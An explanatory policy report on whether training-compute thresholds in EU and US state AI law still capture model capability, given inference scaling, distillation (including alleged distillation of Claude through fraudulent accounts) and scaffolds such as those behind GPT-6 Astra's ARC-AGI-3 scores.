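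The argument holds only if a model keeps improving over the whole 10,000-fold increase. Ord acknowledged that with many techniques, more computation eventually stops helping, but he expected developers to raise that limit quickly. He pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 and o1-mini were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model can make use of such an increase.

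Ord later made a milder claim. In February he had written of "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds. In October he wrote in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the London research group GovAI, that inference scaling would "complicate" it. He added that models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models would probably still exceed the thresholds.

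### A test across many models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A model that could make up for less training with more computation at the time of use would weaken that ban.

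He took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and matched them with Epoch AI's figures for training compute. The main analysis covers four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark he sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

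In every six-month release period he examined, Ruiloba Portilla found that scores rose with the number of tokens, but by less and less, and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks their scores peaked at a higher number of tokens. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend over the years.

He then grouped the runs by training compute, in steps of half an order of magnitude from 10^22 to 10^27 operations. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. This is evidence against the strong form of Ord's argument, because a weaker model whose score plateaus early cannot catch up by generating more tokens.

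Training compute may not explain the whole difference between bands, because each band contains different models, and companies that can afford more compute may also have better data and more skilled engineers. For most closed models, training compute is only estimated. Ruiloba Portilla says his main limitation is a shortage of data, because few runs remain once he sorts them by training compute, tokens and release date together. He also did not test repeated attempts with a checker, the kind of extra computation that may replace the most training.

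### The two gpt-oss models compared

Comparing two models from one developer with the same release date avoids some of these problems. On Epoch AI's estimates, gpt-oss-120b took 4.94 × 10^24 operations to train and gpt-oss-20b took 5.49 × 10^23, a ninefold difference. The larger model scored higher at every reasoning effort Ruiloba Portilla compared. To find out which model gained more from extra tokens, he calculated a slope for each model on each benchmark:

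slope = (score at high effort − score at low effort) / log10(tokens at high effort / tokens at low effort)

On SciCode, which tests whether a model can write programs that solve research problems in science, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as much per tenfold increase in tokens as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests how well a model handles customer-service requests, the smaller model's score rose more. Ruiloba Portilla describes the 5.15 as extra performance per token, but it is a ratio of gains per tenfold increase in tokens.

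The figure of 5.15 is sensitive to small changes in the scores. His method uses only the low and high settings, so each slope depends on two scores and the ratio on four. For example, if the larger model gains 5 points and the smaller one gains 1 over the same increase in tokens, the ratio is 5. If the smaller model gained 2 points instead, the ratio would be 2.5.

He suggests that the larger model gains more on harder benchmarks, while the smaller one can already solve many of the problems in easier ones. This supports compute thresholds to some extent, because if a small model gains little from extra tokens on hard problems, running it for longer on those problems is a poor substitute for training. But he concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks, the opposite of what these slopes suggest.

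Two other studies tested the same models. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, found that both models did better at high effort than at medium. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b ranked eleventh in the main ranking, ahead of three models of similar or larger size. Both models also spent more tokens on questions they got wrong, so a long answer can be a sign that the model is stuck.

*Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports that the 120b model consistently did worse than the 20b model. But the models' answers averaged only about 200 tokens, so the study probably reveals little about long reasoning.

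### The exchange rate between training and inference

Ruiloba Portilla also estimates how many more tokens a model needs to make up for a tenth of the training compute. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens over the whole benchmark, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his own numbers give less:

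1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4, and log10(14.4) ≈ 1.16

An increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25, or about 2.8 million tokens. The post does not explain the difference. Perhaps he read 14.4 as 1.4 × 10 and mistook the 1.4 for the exponent.

The correction doesn't change his comparison with Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, who estimated that 1 to 2 orders of magnitude more inference could save about 1 order of training on most language tasks. Both 1.16 and 1.4 are in that range. Their estimates for other tasks differ widely:

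| Source and kind of task | Extra computation per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, step-by-step reasoning or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, many cheap attempts that a program can check | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
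| Ord's rule of thumb | about 27 times | 10 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated, GPQA Diamond | 25 times (in tokens) | 10 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 14 times (in tokens) | 10 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings only in coding problems and formal mathematical proofs. They also found that combining two techniques usually saves less than the sum of their separate savings, and estimated that most combinations save at most 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of compute. Their estimates date from 2023, before reasoning models. A model that already writes long answers has used part of this gain, so users may have less left to gain.

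Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation, because a larger model uses more operations per token. Ord's appendix assumes that a developer who uses ten times more training compute typically makes the model about three times larger. If so, 14.4 times as many tokens from the smaller model take only about 4.6 times as many operations, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. The gpt-oss models differ less in operations per token. The 120b has 5.1 billion active parameters and the 20b has 3.6 billion, a ratio of 1.4, which would make the increase in operations about tenfold. On either assumption, making up for reduced training compute takes less additional inference compute than Ruiloba Portilla's headline figure suggests.

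gpt-oss-120b was trained with 4.94 × 10^24 operations, about half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of California's. At a rate of 1.16 to 1.4 orders of magnitude more tokens for each order of magnitude of training compute, a user would need 2.3 to 2.7 times as many tokens to match a typical model at the EU's threshold, and 33 to 67 times as many to match one at California's. The estimate for California is much less certain, because the model may stop improving with more tokens before it reaches that level.

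### One expensive answer and a billion cheap ones

How much a user can gain depends partly on how many answers they need. Running gpt-oss-120b takes about 10^10 operations per token, two for each active parameter. Making 1,000 attempts at one problem, with 100,000 tokens each, would take 100 million tokens and about 10^18 operations, roughly one five-millionth of the model's training compute. A single H100 running at a tenth of its rated speed would finish in about three hours.

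If a company used the same amount of computation on each of a billion questions a day, it would use 10^27 operations daily, about 200 times the model's training compute, and would need more than 100 million H100s at that speed. At 1,000 tokens per question, it would need about 1,200 H100s. Ord makes the same point about the number of copies a company can run. If each copy uses 100 times more computation, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

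A compute threshold could therefore partly reassure a government that worries about a model's effect on the whole economy, because cost limits how widely anyone can offer results at this level. The threshold does little to guard against someone who needs only one good result. Ord's example is an actor who wants the information needed to make chemical or biological weapons, but breaking into computers may be a better one. Villalobos and Atkinson found that extra inference helps least when a task needs specific facts that the model never learned. Breaking into computers is closer to the case where they found it helps most, because a program can check each attempt.

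AI companies are also well placed to pay for answers that take a lot of computation. Villalobos and Atkinson expected them to offer the public cheap versions of their models while using much more computation per answer internally, for example to speed up their own research.

The cost barrier doesn't last long, either. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. On its hard mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, a score of about 27 per cent took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Because the newer model's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months. If the trend holds, something that costs 14 to 25 times too much for wide use today would be affordable in one to two years.

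Ruiloba Portilla calculates a faster median fall, of 73-fold a year, for reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's index. But averaging the same data another way gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one outlying group. Epoch's slower rate is safer to plan with, though Epoch warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models. Computing capacity is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

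### What a trigger on inference could measure

A government could try to count computation at the time of use as well as in training, and cloud providers already collect much of the data. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models, based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial use. Providers record the tokens in each request for billing, often with a separate count for reasoning, and they identify customers and limit each customer's use. Ansari stresses that a technology's existence doesn't show it would work as regulation. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed on five and rated the other two slightly more cautiously.

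It is hard to choose a usage threshold for reporting. A limit on each request would miss parallel attempts, which look like a thousand ordinary requests. A limit on each customer's total would flag the wrong customers. The 100 million tokens in the example above equal 100,000 ordinary answers of 1,000 tokens, so a company with a modest customer-service chatbot could easily use more than someone working on a cyberattack. An attacker can also split the work between several accounts or providers.

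Ord objects that such a limit would regulate what people do with a model, while current thresholds regulate the model itself. A developer can calculate a model's training compute once, but cannot know in advance how much computation each customer will use. Ansari adds that a fixed limit on inference would go out of date, as one on training does, because better methods get the same result with less computation. He also compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and thinks it would raise harder privacy questions than monitoring training runs.

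The providers' data also cover only the models they run. Ansari rated each of the 20 measures against adversaries with different resources and roles. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because it can use its own chips, where no provider's meters, filters or limits apply. Three measures offered partial protection: limits on usage, proof that a model ran inside a protected part of a chip, and cryptographic signatures on an AI agent's actions.

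For gpt-oss, a much weaker adversary can escape the providers' controls too. Anyone can download the models, and a person who rents or owns a few H100s can run them at any reasoning effort without an AI company recording the token count. A reporting trigger based on inference would therefore work best for closed models that people use through the developer's own service, because the developer already has the records.

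Regulators could instead require developers to test models at the most computation users can apply. *The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget a customer can set and test for dangerous abilities at that maximum. For high-risk uses, they would also keep logs of the model's reasoning. He acknowledges that a declared maximum means little for open models, whose developers could only state one in the documentation. The maximum also doesn't account for agents, which may call a model hundreds of times for one task, so the total can far exceed the maximum for each call.

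Ord reports that the EU's Code of Practice, which details what the AI Act requires of the most advanced models, already tells developers to take inference compute into account. But this applies only to upper-tier models, so a model below 10^25 operations is exempt unless the Commission designates it as upper-tier. Ord notes that the EU could rely more on tests of ability under its existing law, but California could not under SB 53.

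Ord also considers a second, lower threshold of about 10^24 operations of pre-training, for models with post-training that lets them benefit from heavy inference. By Epoch's estimates, gpt-oss-120b would probably be above it and gpt-oss-20b below. He worries that the extra condition would make a simple rule less clear. The condition may also exclude very few models, since most leading developers now train their models to reason at length. The second threshold would then work much like lowering the first one to 10^24.

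A lower threshold would bring in more models, but testing them at high effort need not take much compute. A test of 200 questions with 100 million tokens for each would take gpt-oss-120b about 570 H100-hours, compared with 2.1 million for its training. The same test would take about 56,000 H100-hours for a model with 500 billion active parameters. Villalobos and Atkinson add that such tests can help with forecasting, because many people will later be able to afford capabilities that are very expensive to use today.

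## Distilled models: capability copied from a larger model

Distillation lets a developer copy the abilities of an expensive model into one that is much cheaper to run. A student model learns from a teacher model, which is usually larger. Compute thresholds work poorly for distilled models because much of the computation behind the student's abilities went into training the teacher.

### What the student learns from

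In the original form of distillation, the student copies the teacher's predictions. At each point in a text, a language model scores every possible next token. Ordinary pre-training shows a model only which token came next. A student also sees the teacher's scores for the other tokens, so it learns that "large" would have fitted almost as well as "big" and that "purple" would not have fitted at all. Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI say that with a strong teacher, each operation of the student's training can add more ability than it would in ordinary pre-training.

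The teacher can also write text for the student to train on. This is a form of synthetic data, and it works through an ordinary chat service because it requires only the teacher's answers. The Chinese company Moonshot also used models to build practice environments for its Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and scoring rules. Developers also use models to select the best human writing. This takes computation and improves the student but creates no new text, so it is unclear whether a rule on synthetic data covers it.

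Published compute savings from distillation are hard to compare. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite MiniMA, which used a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, a version of Meta's Llama 2. These figures exaggerate the saving because they compare a student with a teacher that is usually somewhat better. It is fairer to compare the student with an ordinary model that performs equally well. In the data that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than such a model. At that rate, a student trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would match an ordinary model trained with 10^26, California's threshold.

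### Three compute bills

Distillation uses computation to train the teacher, generate the teacher's outputs and train the student. Suppose a company trains a teacher with a trillion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^26 operations. It then trains a student with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 3 per cent as many operations, the same share as for DistilBERT. The teacher generated one trillion of those tokens, using two operations per active parameter for each token.

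| Computation | Operations | Does the EU count it for the student? | Does California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Producing the teacher's text | 2 × 10^24 | Yes, if the text is private | The law doesn't mention it |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 | No | Probably not |
| Student's total | | 8 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |

The teacher model is at 20 times the EU's threshold and twice California's. The student model is below both, and its total under California's rules is 6 per cent of the state's threshold.

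Whether the student crosses the EU threshold depends on how the company distils. If the teacher scored every possible next token throughout the student's 10 trillion tokens of training text, that alone would take 2 × 10^25 operations, more than three times as many as the student's own training. The company would presumably have to count them, which would put the student over the threshold. A developer that wants to stay below it would do better to have the teacher write a smaller amount of text.

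If the company releases the teacher, the teacher must also meet the rules, and regulators learn the source of the student's abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a company could keep an "incognito" teacher above the threshold and sell only the student. They say this tactic would work only if regulators failed to check for models that companies never release. In California, such a company would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, so it would have to report serious incidents. But it would not have to publish a transparency report on the student, which isn't a frontier model, or on the teacher, which it never deployed.

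### Llama 4, phi-4 and DeepSeek's small models

Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with a much larger model, Behemoth, as the teacher. It trained the mid-sized model, Maverick, by codistillation, in which the student learns from the teacher while the teacher is still training. Meta released both students in April 2025, before it had finished training Behemoth. Even a rule that counted the teacher's training compute would have needed a way to handle a total that was still rising.

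Microsoft's phi-4 learned from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote much of phi-4's training text. Even when synthetic data takes 25 per cent of the pre-training budget, as it did for phi-4, counting that data changes a model's EU status only if its other training took between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The EU's decision to count private synthetic data therefore makes little difference to most distilled models.

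DeepSeek's small models learned to reason much better by copying R1 than through reinforcement learning. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which it made by fine-tuning versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples from R1. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics competition AIME 2024. The same base model scored 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

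Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, R1 would have used about 6 × 10^20 operations to write them, and the 32-billion-parameter model about 1.5 × 10^21 to train on them once. Under the EU's one-third rule, DeepSeek would have become the provider of the modified model only at roughly 10^24 operations, hundreds of times more than this. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold would not have covered this model either, because R1 itself was probably well below 10^25.

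### Distillation through a rival's interface

A company can also distil a model it doesn't own by paying for access and saving the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek and others to a US House committee earlier that month, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026).

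| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by AI agents, and the use of tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |

The accounts came mostly through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases, it says, other companies in the industry had seen the same activity on their own platforms. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched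 the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax allegedly moved almost half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

A student model's developer can get more than answers from the larger model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produces the long step-by-step examples that reasoning models train on. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

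Anthropic's account is detailed, but the company published no logs that outsiders could check. It also competes with these companies and used the post to argue for export controls on chips. Even if every request took place, the numbers don't show how much the answers improved the student models. Anthropic says the companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models but doesn't quantify this.

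The dispute resumed over Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in mid-July 2026. On 22 July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. ASCII's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026), a Japanese news report from the following days, found no official comment from Moonshot or Anthropic.

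Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good answer to the claim that K3 as a whole came from Fable, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stage of post-training, for which two weeks might be enough, or used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February. Other researchers Shen quotes objected that the government had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

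China's Commerce Ministry also said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by a Georgetown University research center, describes the statement as Beijing's first direct response over K3. The ministry gave no details of how Moonshot trained the model.

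The closest thing to an independent check came from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. His statistical analysis found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. But people post conversations with Claude online and share data sets made with it, so the finding can't show who collected the text, how much there was or which version of Claude wrote it.

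Distillation through an interface adds almost nothing to an operation count, whoever is right about K3. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic described in February had averaged 10,000 tokens, and Claude had 500 billion active parameters, producing the answers would have taken 1.6 × 10^23 operations. That total, divided among three companies, is less than 2 per cent of the EU's threshold.

### Rules that try to reach the teacher

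The first version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed treated a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one and its own compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act dropped this clause and uses California's definition, which doesn't mention distillation.

The cost condition spared small projects but left a gap. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, training the student in the worked example would have cost about $4.2 million, so the act would not have covered it. If the cost of producing the teacher's text had also counted, the total would have been $5.6 million and the act would have applied. DeepSeek's small models would have been far below the limit.

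A rule of this kind is easy to follow when one company owns both models. A developer that buys another company's answers knows how many tokens it received, because it paid for them. To calculate how much computation produced them, it also needs the teacher's number of active parameters, which the makers of closed models rarely publish. It can still estimate a range. For 100 billion tokens, a teacher with 100 billion to a trillion active parameters would have used 2 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 operations, which is too little to change the EU total much.

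The teacher's training compute is much harder to find out. Its owner has no reason to tell a customer, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a student's developer might not know whether the teacher was above 10^26 operations. The developer can more easily say which model it used. The EU already has to publish a list of models in its upper tier, so the Commission could require a notice from anyone who trains a general-purpose model largely on the outputs of a listed model.

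A developer may not even know which model it has copied from. A reseller may pass requests to a different model from the one it advertises, and text from the web may contain unlabelled passages written by models. A developer that used fraudulent accounts would also have a strong reason not to declare them. The teacher model's owner sees the requests and could report suspicious patterns to a regulator, but it would be reporting on a competitor.

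### Models that write training data for their successors

The student can be as large as its teacher. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord describes a loop in which a model produces the training data for a better model of the same size. This method, called iterated distillation and amplification, has a precedent in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system for playing the board game Go.

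AlphaGo Zero's training repeated these steps:

1. The model looked at a position and estimated which moves a skilled player might choose and who would win.
2. A search program called the model thousands of times to explore possible continuations, and so found better moves than the model did on its own. This is the amplification.
3. The model plus search played 25,000 games against itself.
4. Further training made the model's immediate guesses more like the moves that the search had found, and its forecasts more like the results of the games. This is the distillation.
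5. The improved model guided a new search, which found better moves still.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. The gains stopped after 40 days and 29 million games. By then AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version and just over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, it was still about as good as a human professional.

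With language models, long reasoning would take the place of the search. A developer would have a model reason at length, train a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat the process with the new model. If this worked, each generation would be better than the last, even when using little computation per answer.

Ord doubts that it would be that simple. The gains might level off quickly, each round might take too long, or later models might need many more parameters to keep learning. Go also has exact rules, so a program can always determine who won. Mathematics and programming are similar because a computer can often check a proof or run a program. For an essay or a business plan, the developer would have to rely on another model's assessment, and its errors could carry over into the next generation.

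The loop could run for a long time before it crossed a threshold. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters might be trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. In each round it writes a trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^23 operations, and the developer trains it further on the best tenth, which takes 6 × 10^22. The EU's rule counts the operations used to write the discarded tokens, so the total would pass 10^25 in the twentieth round. If California counted only the training, the model would need almost 1,600 rounds to pass 10^26. Ord also expected the loop to cross the EU's threshold, but warned that a company could improve its models greatly before it deployed one and outsiders found out.

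Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of such a loop in public data and found that developers are making models smaller than the size that gives the lowest error for their training compute, known as the Chinchilla-optimal size. Relative to that size, models shrank by about half every 15 months, and developers trained them on more tokens to make up for it. A smaller model costs less to run, which helps a company that wants to generate a lot of training data.

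Running models is also getting cheaper. He calculated that the cost of reaching a given score on a fixed set of benchmarks fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year. At that rate, reasoning examples that cost $10 million to produce one year would cost about $140,000 the next.

Both trends make the loop cheaper, but they would appear even if no company had tried it, because developers serve huge numbers of customers and want their models to be cheap to run. The shrinking also has limits. One study that Ruiloba Portilla cites found that below a certain size, a model can't learn rare and complex tasks however much data it sees. He did not observe the loop itself and says his data cannot show whether any laboratory is running one. Training records that named the model behind each batch of synthetic data could show this, but none of the EU or state rules requires developers to publish them.

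## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: capability added by the software around a model

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of results for the model on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one scaffold (the software around the model) and 99.9 per cent with another. ARC Prize tested the same model both times, so the number of operations used to train it cannot explain the difference.

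### The parts of a scaffold

A language model keeps no memory between calls. It has only its parameters and the text the scaffold sends, and the context window limits the length of that text. On a long task, the record of earlier steps outgrows the window. The part of the scaffold that handles this is called context management. A simple scaffold drops the oldest text, while a better one uses compaction, in which a model summarizes the conversation so far and continues from the summary.

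Memory keeps information outside the context window, usually in files that the model can reread. Tools let the model act. The model writes a request, such as code to run or a web page to fetch, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI report that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without. They also attribute the skill of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, to tools and database access, not extra training.

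In a planning loop, the model repeatedly proposes a step, the scaffold carries it out, and the model revises its plan based on the result. NVIDIA ran its research system AVO in such a loop for seven days to speed up a program for its own chips. AVO tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions of the program, and the result was up to 3.5 per cent faster than NVIDIA's standard library. A scaffold can also run several models, or several copies of one model, at once. In AVO, a supervisor watches for signs that the main agent is stuck repeating itself and can steer it to another approach.

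### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without rules or a stated goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things. Its score combines how much of a game the player completes with how few actions the player needs, compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 62.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that Astra finished 62.7 per cent of the games. ARC Prize ran Astra on its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish, at six settings of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

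| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward through a game, but it must select what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management. It passes the model's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to customers, from one request to the next, and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

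OpenAI had already argued that this mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, describes how the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in the official harness. After every move the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again with only a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both settings enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

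Astra's results fit this explanation. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. They also cost less at every effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

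ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every model is tested under the same conditions. It also believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. According to The Decoder, the foundation kept custom scaffolds off its official leaderboard when the benchmark launched because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software for the task. In a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-made scaffold and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

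Comparing scores across the two conditions is misleading. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW, which had made the same mistake in its launch coverage, gives the fair comparison as 62.7 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for Sol.

### What the gap measures

The difference is too large to be chance. ARC Prize runs each test only once, and the Standard scores are uneven (Astra did worse at low effort than with none), but the lowest Provider Adapter score is still 34 points above the highest Standard one. However, ARC Prize introduced retained reasoning and compaction together, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed.

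The Provider Adapter also gave Astra no knowledge of the games. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness may have hidden an ability that training had already produced. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but the effect on Sol supports it. Whether the ability came from training or the harness matters little to a regulator, because customers use the model with those settings on and get whatever abilities the better harness brings out. A safety test needs the highest score anyone is likely to reach, even though ARC Prize needs a fair comparison between companies.

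The 99.9 per cent score is also weaker evidence of ability outside the games than it appears. The games have fixed rules and a clear end, and ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Available estimates put Astra's training above 10^26 operations, so compute thresholds did not miss it. The case matters because a scaffold could add just as much to a model below the threshold without changing its count of training operations.

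It is less clear whether the surrounding software could raise a weak model to the level of a strong one. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize's testing policy treats a difference of up to 15 points between the public games and the easier semi-private ones as normal, but even with 15 points added, Sol would still score below Astra in the plain harness.

By contrast, NVIDIA's AVO system, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 100 per cent on the 25 public games, while ARC Prize reports about 30 per cent for Opus 5 in its own tests. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the reasoning settings and test set-up also differed. Anyone designing a scaffold can also see the public games, so the score may be lower on unseen ones.

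### Land's system on ARC-AGI-2

The company that developed Astra also provided its better scaffold, but an independent researcher who had trained no model held the record on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes his system, which he built alone with AI help. In February 2026 ARC Prize verified its score at 72.9 per cent, the highest on the leaderboard. The best entry for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2 per cent.

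ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. Land's system works on each puzzle in three stages:

1. It collects up to 29 answers from GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some calls present the puzzle as text, some as a slightly distorted picture, and some ask for a program that produces the answer. If the early answers agree, the system stops there.
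2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the answers together with the reasoning behind them, and name the two most likely to be right. They may also propose an answer of their own.
3. The system gives two points to each judge's first choice and one to the second, and submits the two grids with the most points, since the benchmark allows two guesses.

Land designed the judging stage for puzzles on which most of the answers are wrong in the same way. On the public puzzles, it solved 7 more of the 167 test grids than a simple majority vote would have, a gain of about 4 percentage points. Most of the gain over a single model therefore probably came from the many varied attempts, so part of what Land added was extra computation per answer. But he found that a fixed reasoning template and repeated refinement of one answer made results worse, because the attempts became too alike. Google's Gemini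 3 Deep Think cost more per puzzle than Land's system ($77.16 against $38.99) but scored lower, at 45.1 per cent.

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 54.0 per cent also came from a scaffold. Land lists it among the standalone models in his abstract but credits it to Poetiq, whose system refines the model's answers, in his table. This does not change the margin over GPT-5.2 Pro.

Running the system on the 120 semi-private puzzles cost about $4,700, or $38.99 each. Land used no training compute, so he was far below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models, and he was not a frontier developer under California's law. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have duties for the three models, but those duties come from what each company trained, and none of them built the combination.

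### Models and systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system. The model is what training produces. The system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, and includes the scaffold. One company can provide both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. According to Zacherl (2025) in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition of the EU's code by one of its drafters, a company that only builds someone else's model into a system is a downstream provider, not the provider of a new model. Land would be a downstream provider because his scaffold does not change the model's parameters.

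The Act does regulate some AI systems directly, but its strictest rules for them apply to uses that it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. This classification depends on what a system is for, so a scaffold that makes a system much more capable doesn't by itself make the system high-risk under the Act.

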